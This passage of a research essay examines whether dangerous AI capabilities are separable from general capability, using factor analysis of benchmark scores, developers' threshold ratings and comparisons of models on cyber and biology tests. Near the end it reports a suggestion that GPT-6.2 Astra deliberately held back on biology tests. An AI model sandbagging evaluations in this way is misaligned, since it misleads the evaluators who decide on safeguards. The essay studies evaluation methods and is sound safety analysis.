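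Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a demanding test of this kind for psychology, which looks for cases where, as results on one task improve, results on another sometimes rise and sometimes fall. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied a version of it to studies of reasoning and category learning that other psychologists had cited as evidence for two separate mental processes. Many of the dissociations disappeared, because the original studies had assumed that equal changes in a score reflect equal changes in the underlying process. Without that assumption, a single process could explain the results.

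By this standard, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is at most a single dissociation. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 was slightly better than Opus 5 at finding flaws and much better at taking programs over, so the two models rank in the same order on both. A crossing would require Opus 5 to be clearly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

A crossing also has to be reliable. If two models are equally good at everything, chance decides which comes out ahead on each test, and they will swap places between two tests about half the time. Suppose that each test has 100 independent questions and that both models would get about half of them right. The standard error of the difference between their scores, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is then:

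√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

If one model leads another by 3 points on one test and trails it by 4 on the other, that reversal is not evidence that the two capabilities are separable. Larger reversals will also turn up by chance when someone compares dozens of models on dozens of tasks, so a striking one needs confirming on fresh questions.

Even a reliable crossing has several possible explanations. More ability may sometimes lower a score. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), switching off part of the Falcon model slightly improved its result on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A more capable model might also refuse more of the dangerous tasks, or the testers might have put less work into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best.

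If testers can rule out these explanations, a crossing shows that the models differ in at least two ways that affect their scores, which counts against a single ability determining both scores. It does not prove that the two tasks have separate mechanisms. One difference could be in general reasoning and the other in knowledge of a particular subject, or the tasks could use the same parts of the model in different proportions, as abstract and concrete words did in Plaut's network.

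Nor would a lack of crossings prove that there is only one ability, since companies may be improving many skills at once.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for separability uses test results to conclude that dangerous capabilities are distinct skills and will remain so. Many people would like to conclude also that developers can leave one dangerous skill out of a model or delete it. Scores from finished models do not establish this, because they are mainly evidence about statistical separability, while leaving out or deleting a skill requires separability by training or by removal. The argument for separability has four premises, and each faces a serious objection.

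1. **Results on dangerous capabilities are uneven.** The unevenness may appear only in comparison with humans. If all models have much the same profile, it does not show that one danger can rise without another.

2. **The unevenness is real and not an artefact of testing.** A capability that seems to be missing might appear with a different test format, better tools, a larger budget or more practice at getting the model to perform.

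3. **Distinct skills explain the unevenness better than one shared core does.** A single ability can produce jagged profiles too, and distinct skills do not easily explain transfer between distant fields. In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), training a small model on games raised its algebra results by 21.8%, even though it did poorly at the games themselves.

4. **Skills that are distinct now will stay distinct in stronger models.** A skill that today's models lack may simply come later in a common order of learning, like the one Liu and colleagues found in much smaller models. If so, the gap between two dangerous capabilities is only a delay, and it will close as models improve.

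## The general factor in benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests correlates positively. Charles Spearman found one in human test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, explained it. People who think AI capabilities share a common core can similarly argue that if scores in hacking, biology and mathematics rise together, one ability may be raising them. The correlations are strong, but several different causes could produce them.

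### From correlations to a general factor

A researcher starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Tests use different scales, so the researcher converts each column to z-scores relative to the average model. Every test then has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The researcher then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

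Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across models, which is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests.

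The calculation is short if all K tests have the same positive correlation, r, with one another. Every test then gets the same weight, 1/√K, and the variance of the first component is:

(1/K) × [K + K(K − 1)r] = 1 + (K − 1)r

Inside the brackets, K is the sum of the tests' own variances, and K(K − 1)r is what their correlations add. The total variance of K standardised tests is K, so the first component's share of it is:

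share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For five tests that all correlate at 0.68, this gives (1 + 4 × 0.68)/5, or about 74%. With the same correlation, two tests would give 84% and a hundred tests 68%. Even five unrelated tests would give 20%. The 74% follows from the number of tests and their correlation, so it adds no evidence of a powerful common cause beyond the correlation itself.

Factor analysis, a related method, treats each score as a loading multiplied by a general factor, plus a part specific to that test. The general factor is the one dimension that best summarises the scores, and a test's loading is its correlation with that factor. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 and share nothing else, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Factor analysts often report percentages of the variance that the tests share, while PCA percentages are of the total variance, so the two are not directly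 comparable.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Many use parallel analysis, which means generating random tables of the same size as the real one and keeping only the factors larger than random data would usually produce.

### One large factor in most samples

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The models are all now several generations old. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that their general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40–60% for the first component in typical human test batteries. Ilić and Gignac thought the factor was better described as achievement (what a model has learned) than as intelligence.

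Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, but their data covered only 29 models and 27 tasks. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that Maimon and colleagues recovered eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using rules other than parallel analysis.

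Later samples mostly point to one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

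Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the same company's leaderboard. It covered 421 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting), but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or involve many steps of using tools. One is Terminal-Bench, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Parallel analysis did not support a factor for these four separate from exam-style questions. Zhu then predicted scores on each of the four from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between configurations, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors reliably did better with the most accurate prediction methods, but the average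 did better with methods based on decision trees. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If models' skills in different subjects varied independently, the second figure would be close to zero. Some of these correlations are imprecise because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included.

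This agreement is the reason for the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale of general capability. Epoch AI also ran a PCA on the 39 benchmarks behind the index, and the first component captured about half the variance. That is well below the roughly 69% that the formula gives for 39 benchmarks correlating at 0.68. Missing data may explain part of the gap, since most models lack scores on most of the benchmarks and Epoch AI filled in the missing scores with estimates from similar models.

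A general factor can also coexist with narrower ones. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with the number of weights in a model, while several of the narrow factors hardly changed.

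Training seemed to affect the narrow factors separately. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the instruction-following factor and somewhat worse on the factor for MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. Capabilities must be able to change independently like this if training is to separate them. But Hardy and colleagues compared models that different groups had already built, so the tuned models may have differed in other ways. The effect on MuSR was also much less stable than the effect on instruction-following.

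### How much of the factor is progress over time?

Newer models are better at almost everything, and that alone would make scores on unrelated skills correlate. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon test, which covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any benchmark. The best score on Epoch AI's own index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

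Krakauer's data show how large this effect can be. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on individual benchmarks. Suppose that date explains 47% of the variance on one test and 72% on another, and that the tests have nothing else in common. They will still correlate at:

√(0.47 × 0.72) ≈ 0.58

Researchers can adjust for this by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. When Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71. In Zhu's larger sample, the main factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but that drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

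Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for size instead, using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for the number of weights in a model, and that adjusting for size replaces it with two large factors that account for 41% and 36% of the common variance. But nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, appears when Kearns leaves size out and only changes how the scores are scaled, so the scaling seems to have produced the two factors.

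The correlations remain after adjusting for date or size, so neither explains them completely. The adjusted figures are hard to interpret. If newer and larger models have more of a general ability, the adjustment removes part of what it was meant to isolate. It also does not account for other common causes, such as how much each company spends on training data.

### Whether reasoning models have weakened the factor

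Krakauer also tests whether the general factor is breaking up, using a PCA on four benchmarks (general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming) for models from four periods. The table adds the share that the formula above would give for each average correlation.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
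| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The last row covers the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to specialisation, with some models excelling at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling what they have learned. But the 64% comes from four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a first component of about 60%. We can therefore hardly tell from this figure whether a general factor is present, let alone whether it has weakened. Krakauer accepts that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and calls the evidence for a second factor suggestive.

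A comparison with a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, is somewhat better. In that comparison, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. The models may have become more specialised, or they may have become more alike in overall ability, with several close to full marks on some tests. When real differences between models shrink and the random error in their scores does not, correlations fall even if a single ability drives every score. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, from July 2026, also makes a lasting collapse unlikely.

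Krakauer then removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but most of the effect is arithmetic and would appear without any trade-off. If five tests have equal weights in the first component, removing it leaves remainders that add up to zero for every model, so a model with positive remainders on some tests must have negative ones on others. The average correlation between the remainders of K tests must then be about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

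The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate science were correlated (0.59), as were those for school mathematics and programming (0.53). This could reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. But the first correlation was unstable, falling from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

### The deep world, the contingent world and Claudiness

Epoch AI describes two rival explanations of the general factor. In its "deep" world, scores rise together because models have one underlying ability. In its "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. Progress can be just as broad in the contingent world, but Epoch AI points out that a developer has to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. If the money or the training data ran out in one field, progress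 there would stop.

The second component in Epoch AI's PCA is some evidence for the contingent world. It has positive weights on agentic tests, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If all training simply raised one ability, a company's priorities should not affect which kinds of test its models do relatively well on.

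This is weak evidence, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The component was only borderline statistically significant. It also describes what remains after removing general capability, so a Claude model could lead its rivals on both agentic tests and mathematics, or trail them on both, and still score highly because its agentic results were relatively stronger. A high Claudiness score therefore does not show that Claude models beat their rivals on agentic tests and lost to them on mathematics, which is the kind of reversal that would rule out a single ability.

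Epoch AI suggests a stronger test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that was not in the training data and check whether it correlates with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues come close to this with three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks. But the image version of one test, Raven's matrices, in which the model completes a grid of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, although only six models had taken both. Visual puzzle-solving may thus be partly separate from what most benchmarks measure, but with ten models at most, the true correlation behind the 0.09 could easily be 0.6.

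A similar puzzle appears in *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers 83 models in six creative domains. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in their scores, and still accounted for 76.8% after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. By the formula above, the average correlation fell only from about 0.78 to 0.72. If fluid reasoning were the ability behind all the scores, and the researchers had measured it well, controlling for it should have removed most of the correlation. So either the creative tests have something else in common, or the measure of reasoning missed much of the general ability.

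A single scale fits the data less well when people are included. Most people get nearly full marks on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single index can rank both groups correctly on both tests. In 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index to four axes (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests) and fitted human groups alongside the models. This version predicted scores left out of the analysis better than a single axis did.

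The better predictions are evidence against a single ability, but much weaker evidence for these particular four. Scores existed for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes until the researchers assumed that expert humans are at least as good as less skilled ones on every axis, and that new models in a family usually improve on the old. The axis for older tests may partly reflect timing, because the latest models had never taken the tests that define it. Some of the extra axes may be needed mainly to separate people from models, in which case they would be little evidence that models differ from one another in several ways.

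### Correlation without a common ability

A general factor can also arise when tests share many small elements. Krakauer traces this idea to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who proposed it in 1916 as an alternative to Spearman's g. Suppose a model's performance depends on N independent elements, such as facts, habits and techniques. Each test draws on a random fraction p of them, and a model's score on the test is the sum of its strengths on those elements.

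Each test then uses pN elements, and any two tests have p²N in common. All the elements vary equally and independently, so the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the number each one uses:

r = p²N / pN = p

With 1,000 elements and p = 0.68, each test uses 680 elements, and two tests share about 462. Their correlation is therefore 462/680, or 0.68, which matches Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories. The first component of five such tests would account for 74% of the variance, but it would only summarize how much the tests overlap, because nothing in the model corresponds to a general ability.

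Dangerous capabilities could be very difficult to remove even if no single ability connects them to useful ones. Suppose that hacking and ordinary coding each use 680 of the elements, chosen at random. A developer who deletes everything that hacking uses also deletes about 462 of coding's elements. Deleting only the 218 that coding does not need would leave coding intact, but hacking would keep about two-thirds of its elements. If the developer wants to protect five useful capabilities instead of one, only about 2 of hacking's 680 elements are safe to delete (680 × 0.32⁵). Real skills are not random draws, however, and hacking might depend heavily on a few elements that nothing else uses, which would make it easier to remove.

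Krakauer also mentions mutualism, a theory that explains the correlations without an initial common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that human abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more mathematics from books, and mathematics may in turn help with science. A language model might similarly learn to plan better by writing programs and then use that planning in other work.

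The explanations differ mainly in what should happen when a developer trains a model on one skill.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | Effect of training one skill |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Every test depends on it | Other skills improve too, if the training raises the shared ability |
| Common circumstances | Newer and better-funded models get more training in everything | Only the trained skill improves |
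| Thomson's sampling | Tests use overlapping sets of small elements | Other skills improve to the extent that they use the same elements |
| Mutualism | Skills help one another develop | Other skills improve once the trained skill begins to help them |

Scores from finished models fit all four explanations, and more than one may be true. Transfer experiments can better distinguish between them.

### Dangerous-capability tests and the factor

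Most factor analyses use tests of ordinary abilities, so they do not show directly whether dangerous capabilities belong to the same factor. *Safetywashing* (2024) provides some early evidence. It compares models' general capability with their results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The paper reverses the scoring, so models score higher for knowing less. Scores on the biology part had a correlation of −0.875 with general capability and −0.911 with the computing power used to train the models. Hazardous biological knowledge therefore rose closely with both in the models of that time.

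A correlation of 0.875 means that general capability accounted for about 77% of the variance in hazardous knowledge, which leaves considerable room for exceptions. The typical error in predicting hazardous knowledge from general capability is √(1 − 0.77), or roughly half a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one model in twenty will be at least one standard deviation above or below its predicted level. A tester could use general capability as an early warning of hazardous knowledge, but could not safely use it to exempt a particular model from testing.

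WMDP also measures only knowledge. A model can know which techniques are dangerous without being able to guide someone through a laboratory procedure. In the four-axis analysis, WMDP's chemistry and biology questions were among the tests that best defined the axis for scientific knowledge, along with harmless science questions and advanced mathematics. Agentic work was on a different axis. If that division is right, hazardous knowledge is hard to distinguish statistically from ordinary scientific knowledge, while the ability to act on it over many steps may vary more independently.

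Cyber-offence probably depends more on agentic skill. Terminal-Bench's tasks are harmless, but they resemble hacking in that both involve typing commands, reading the results and trying again. Terminal-Bench and Zhu's other work-related tests did not form a separate factor, which is a reason to expect hacking ability to rise with general capability too. This evidence is indirect, since Zhu's benchmarks include no attacks, and exploit development may need knowledge that ordinary computer work does not. Epoch AI has combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index, which can be used to compare progress in hacking with progress in general capability.

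Factor analysis provides even less evidence about persuasion and autonomous replication. Neither ability is among those tested in the data that Zhu, Krakauer, Hardy and colleagues or Haznitrama and colleagues analysed. Even if researchers added such tests, the method might miss these abilities. The ADeLe Team, which produced the ratings of task demands described earlier, points out that factor analysis can detect only differences between models. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, the scores barely vary and no factor appears. A test of autonomous replication that every model fails will correlate with nothing, but it may correlate strongly with general capability as soon as some models begin to pass.

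## One model tested for several dangers

The argument that dangerous capabilities are separable starts from the premise that models perform unevenly across them. The most direct way to check this premise is to test one model in several dangerous domains, because its size, training and release date are then the same for every score.

Google DeepMind was early to test the same models for several dangers. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues tested its Gemini 1.0 models, which are now long out of date, in four areas. They tested persuasion and deception in conversations with human participants, and cyber-offence with capture-the-flag puzzles and searches for flaws in code. To test self-proliferation, they had the models work as agents on tasks an AI system would need to complete to spread to new computers. To test self-reasoning,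 they had the models reason about their own software and change it. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities, though they reported early warning signs. The models did best at persuasion and deception.

That ranking is hard to interpret because the models may have been better at persuasion, or the persuasion tests may have been easier. A fluent chatbot can persuade someone despite a few clumsy sentences, whereas an agent setting up a server may fail because of one wrong command. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set danger thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not for persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation more than a year later.

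### How developers rate their models

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer expects a model to create serious new risks without added safeguards. Developers test each major model against their thresholds and publish the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. OpenAI applies two thresholds, High and Critical, to cyber-offence, to biology and chemistry, and to AI self-improvement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and one for automated AI research. It reports cyber results but has no threshold for them.

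The table combines ratings from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's system cards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's ratings for the two newest models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Cyber-offence | Biology and chemistry | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | High | Below High |
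| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical | High | High |
| Mythos 5 | June | No threshold | Above CB-1, below CB-2 | Below threshold |
| Opus 5 | July | No threshold | Above CB-1, below CB-2 | Below threshold |

Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and, in November, a further upgrade, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic also treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons.

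Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains: cybersecurity, machine-learning research, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's own document, reports that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyber-offence but not its critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's newest model.

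The table would support the premise only if the thresholds were equally hard to cross. Taken at face value, it shows that GPT-6 Astra is exceptional at hacking, can give dangerous help with biology and is limited at AI research.

### Thresholds with different meanings

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cyber-offence. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

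In biology, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The levels have the same names in both domains, but Critical is not necessarily equally difficult to reach in each.

Google DeepMind works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. This is a sensible way to decide when to add safeguards, but it puts the threshold wherever harm becomes possible, which may take far more skill in one field than in another. An attack on a computer network can take place entirely in software, while a biological weapon also requires laboratory work. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the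 main obstacles for novices.

A single ability can therefore produce uneven ratings, just as it can produce uneven scores. If the Critical threshold is 3 in cyber-offence and 5 in biology, a model with a general ability of 4 will be rated Critical only in cyber-offence.

If one ability decides every rating, a stronger model must cross every threshold a weaker one crosses. The four OpenAI models fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol crossed every threshold GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed, plus the Critical threshold in cyber-offence. GPT-6.2 Astra crossed all of these and the High threshold for AI research. As with rankings, this does not prove that there is only one ability. Two models would break the pattern if, for example, one were Critical only in biology and the other only in cyber-offence.

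### Judgement and moving thresholds

Companies may also be more cautious in some domains than in others when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion. But it believes the model does meet the Critical threshold in cyber-offence. Its experts watched Astra break into a widely used browser and an operating system without their guidance. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests, so even this rating depends on how one weighs the evidence.

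A yes-or-no rating also doesn't show how close a model came to a threshold. The table lists Mythos 5 as "below" for both AI research and CB-2. Anthropic described the model as "well below" its human engineers at AI research, but called its decision that the model had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The thresholds also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new definitions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A summary from earlier in the year, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, defines the AI research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Comparing ratings from before and after such a change can make a model's profile appear to shift even though only the definition changed.

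Some dangers have no rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls it odd that Anthropic left cyber-offence out of the core threats in its August report, but acknowledges there is an argument that cyber attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has no threshold for persuasion, so a model could become much more persuasive without any change in its OpenAI ratings.

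### The scores behind one biology rating

The High rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology rests mainly on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a target based on human experts. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Astra's score | Adjusted score | Target from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
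| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Obscure practical knowledge, 60 questions | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 48% | 63% | 36% |

In three of these tests, the target is the 80th-percentile expert score, which is higher than about 80% of the experts' scores. For the questions on obscure knowledge, the target is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

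Astra easily beat the target in virology but missed it when correcting errors in published procedures, even on the adjusted score. Measured against experts, its profile is therefore jagged even within laboratory troubleshooting, though all four results fall under the single label High.

Whether Astra reaches the target for obscure knowledge depends on how its refusals are scored. Its raw score falls short of the target, while its adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct, passes it. The two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions, or about 27 percentage points. Astra would probably have got some of those 16 wrong, so its real ability lies between the two scores. It would need to get 10 of them right to reach the target.

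OpenAI used four other tests to look for Critical ability. The model had to predict the results of real experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell short on all four. In the protein task, its predictions accounted for 40% of the variation in the results, against a target of 60%. OpenAI set that target after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says the choice was difficult.

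### Changes from one model to the next

Comparing two models on the same tests avoids most of the trouble with thresholds, because the difficulty of each test stays the same. On the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ much more in cyber-offence than in biology.

Irregular gave both models 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both models on biology. On its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Sol scored 66.5% and Astra 65.9%. On World-Class Biology, which tests highly specialised knowledge, Sol scored 67.6% and Astra 61.6%.

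The one-ability formula introduced earlier predicts that the ratio between two models' odds of success should be the same on every task. Astra's odds of solving one of Irregular's challenges were about 3.5 times Sol's:

(86/140) / (34/192) ≈ 3.5

If the same ratio held for the pathogen test, Astra should have scored about 87%. It actually scored slightly lower than Sol. This mismatch is much larger than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, and neither test was close to its maximum score. The mismatch could still have causes other than a second ability. The formula assumes a particular curve, and some questions may be so ambiguous that a better model gains nothing on them.

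The World-Class Biology result matters more because Astra did better than Sol at hacking but worse on this test. If the reversal is real, no single ability can explain it, whatever the curve. But the gap is only six points. If the models' errors are independent, the test would need about 500 questions for that gap to be twice its standard error, though fewer would be enough if both models tend to miss the same ones. SecureBio also leaves refused questions out of these scores, so if the models refused different questions, they were not scored on quite the same test.

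SecureBio also tested versions of the models without the usual biological safeguards. One task was to get dangerous DNA sequences past commercial suppliers' screening. Sol scored 0.726 and Astra 0.728, so Astra's stronger refusals cannot fully explain why its biology results barely changed.

Some biological skills did improve. In a test called ReproBAIT, an agent reads published papers and rebuilds the biological AI tools they describe. Without safeguards, Astra reached 83% of the published performance on six tasks, and Sol reached 69%. This work involves programming as much as biology, so the important division may be between carrying out long computer tasks and knowing specialised facts, rather than between cyber-offence and biology. The four-axis version of Epoch AI's index also has separate axes for agentic work and scientific knowledge.

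The next release showed a similar pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no distinct step up. The model gained about three points over GPT-6 Astra on virology and a little on the pathogen test, but scored lower on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. Without safeguards, it scored 69.8% on evading DNA screening, down from 72.8%.

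It is unclear how much better GPT-6.2 Astra was at AI research. GPT-6 Astra had already found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. That score was still below the target for High, but a small improvement might have been enough to change the rating. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately held back on the biology tests, which would make unwillingness look like a lack of skill.

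Anthropic's models provide a similar contrast. Anthropic judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and gave the two the same rating for chemical and biological weapons, although Mythos 5 was far ahead at exploit development. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. If a single ability determined performance in every domain, two models that were equal at AI research would also be equal at exploit development. But "comparable" is a broad judgement, and it could easily miss a difference in ability that is obvious in counts of working exploits. Opus 5 also did not clearly beat Mythos 5 in any of these domains, so their ranking did not reverse from one domain to another.

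These comparisons support the premise better than the ratings do. They show that models can improve at cyber-offence or AI research while improving little on many biology tests. There is less evidence that one model is better in one domain and worse in another, and most of it comes from a single biology test.

### What a fair comparison needs

To say that a model is better at hacking than at biology, testers need to compare it with people in the same way in both domains. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra use different standards. The laboratory troubleshooting test compares the model with experts. Most of the cyber results are shares of flaws exploited or challenges solved, without a human score. In one AI research test, the model speeds up the training of a small language model, and OpenAI gives the best human result. In another, on data science, OpenAI ranks the model's answers against strong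 solutions that it generated with extra computing power. So Astra's 78% for debugging and 41% for correcting laboratory procedures do not show which skill is stronger.

The human experts must be comparable too. OpenAI's target for unpublished laboratory procedures comes from 12 scientists with doctorates. In a group that small, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best person's score, and another 12 scientists might have set a noticeably different target. Testers would also have to choose experts with similar amounts of training across fields and give them similar time and tools. Otherwise, a model could beat the average virologist and lose to the average hacker only because the hackers came from a more select group.

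The tests need to give the model an equal chance to show its ability in each domain. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel, when it attacked the browser and the operating system. OpenAI's main tests for the High threshold in biology, however, were sets of questions.

Each domain also needs several tests. Astra would seem far better than most experts at laboratory troubleshooting if judged only by its virology score, but worse than the best experts if judged only by its score on published procedures. Testers could average the results or, better, report the spread, so readers can see whether the gap between two domains is larger than the gaps within them.

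Judging separability also requires giving several models the same tests in every domain. Independent testers are well placed to do this because they can test models from rival companies. SecureBio, for example, found that versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 59% and 62% on its virology test, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If those two models also took the same tests of cyber-offence, persuasion and AI research, with equal effort on each, testers could see whether they remained level or each was clearly ahead in a different domain.

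## Persuasion

The result of a persuasion test depends on the audience as well as the model, which is one reason Gemini 1.0's good results in persuasion were hard to compare with its weaker results in other areas. Since 2025, researchers have run several trials large enough to show what makes a model persuasive. These trials give some support to the idea that persuasion is separable from general ability, though less than the headline figures suggest.

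### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to a conversation with a model that argues for the statement, and the rest to a control group that has no such conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

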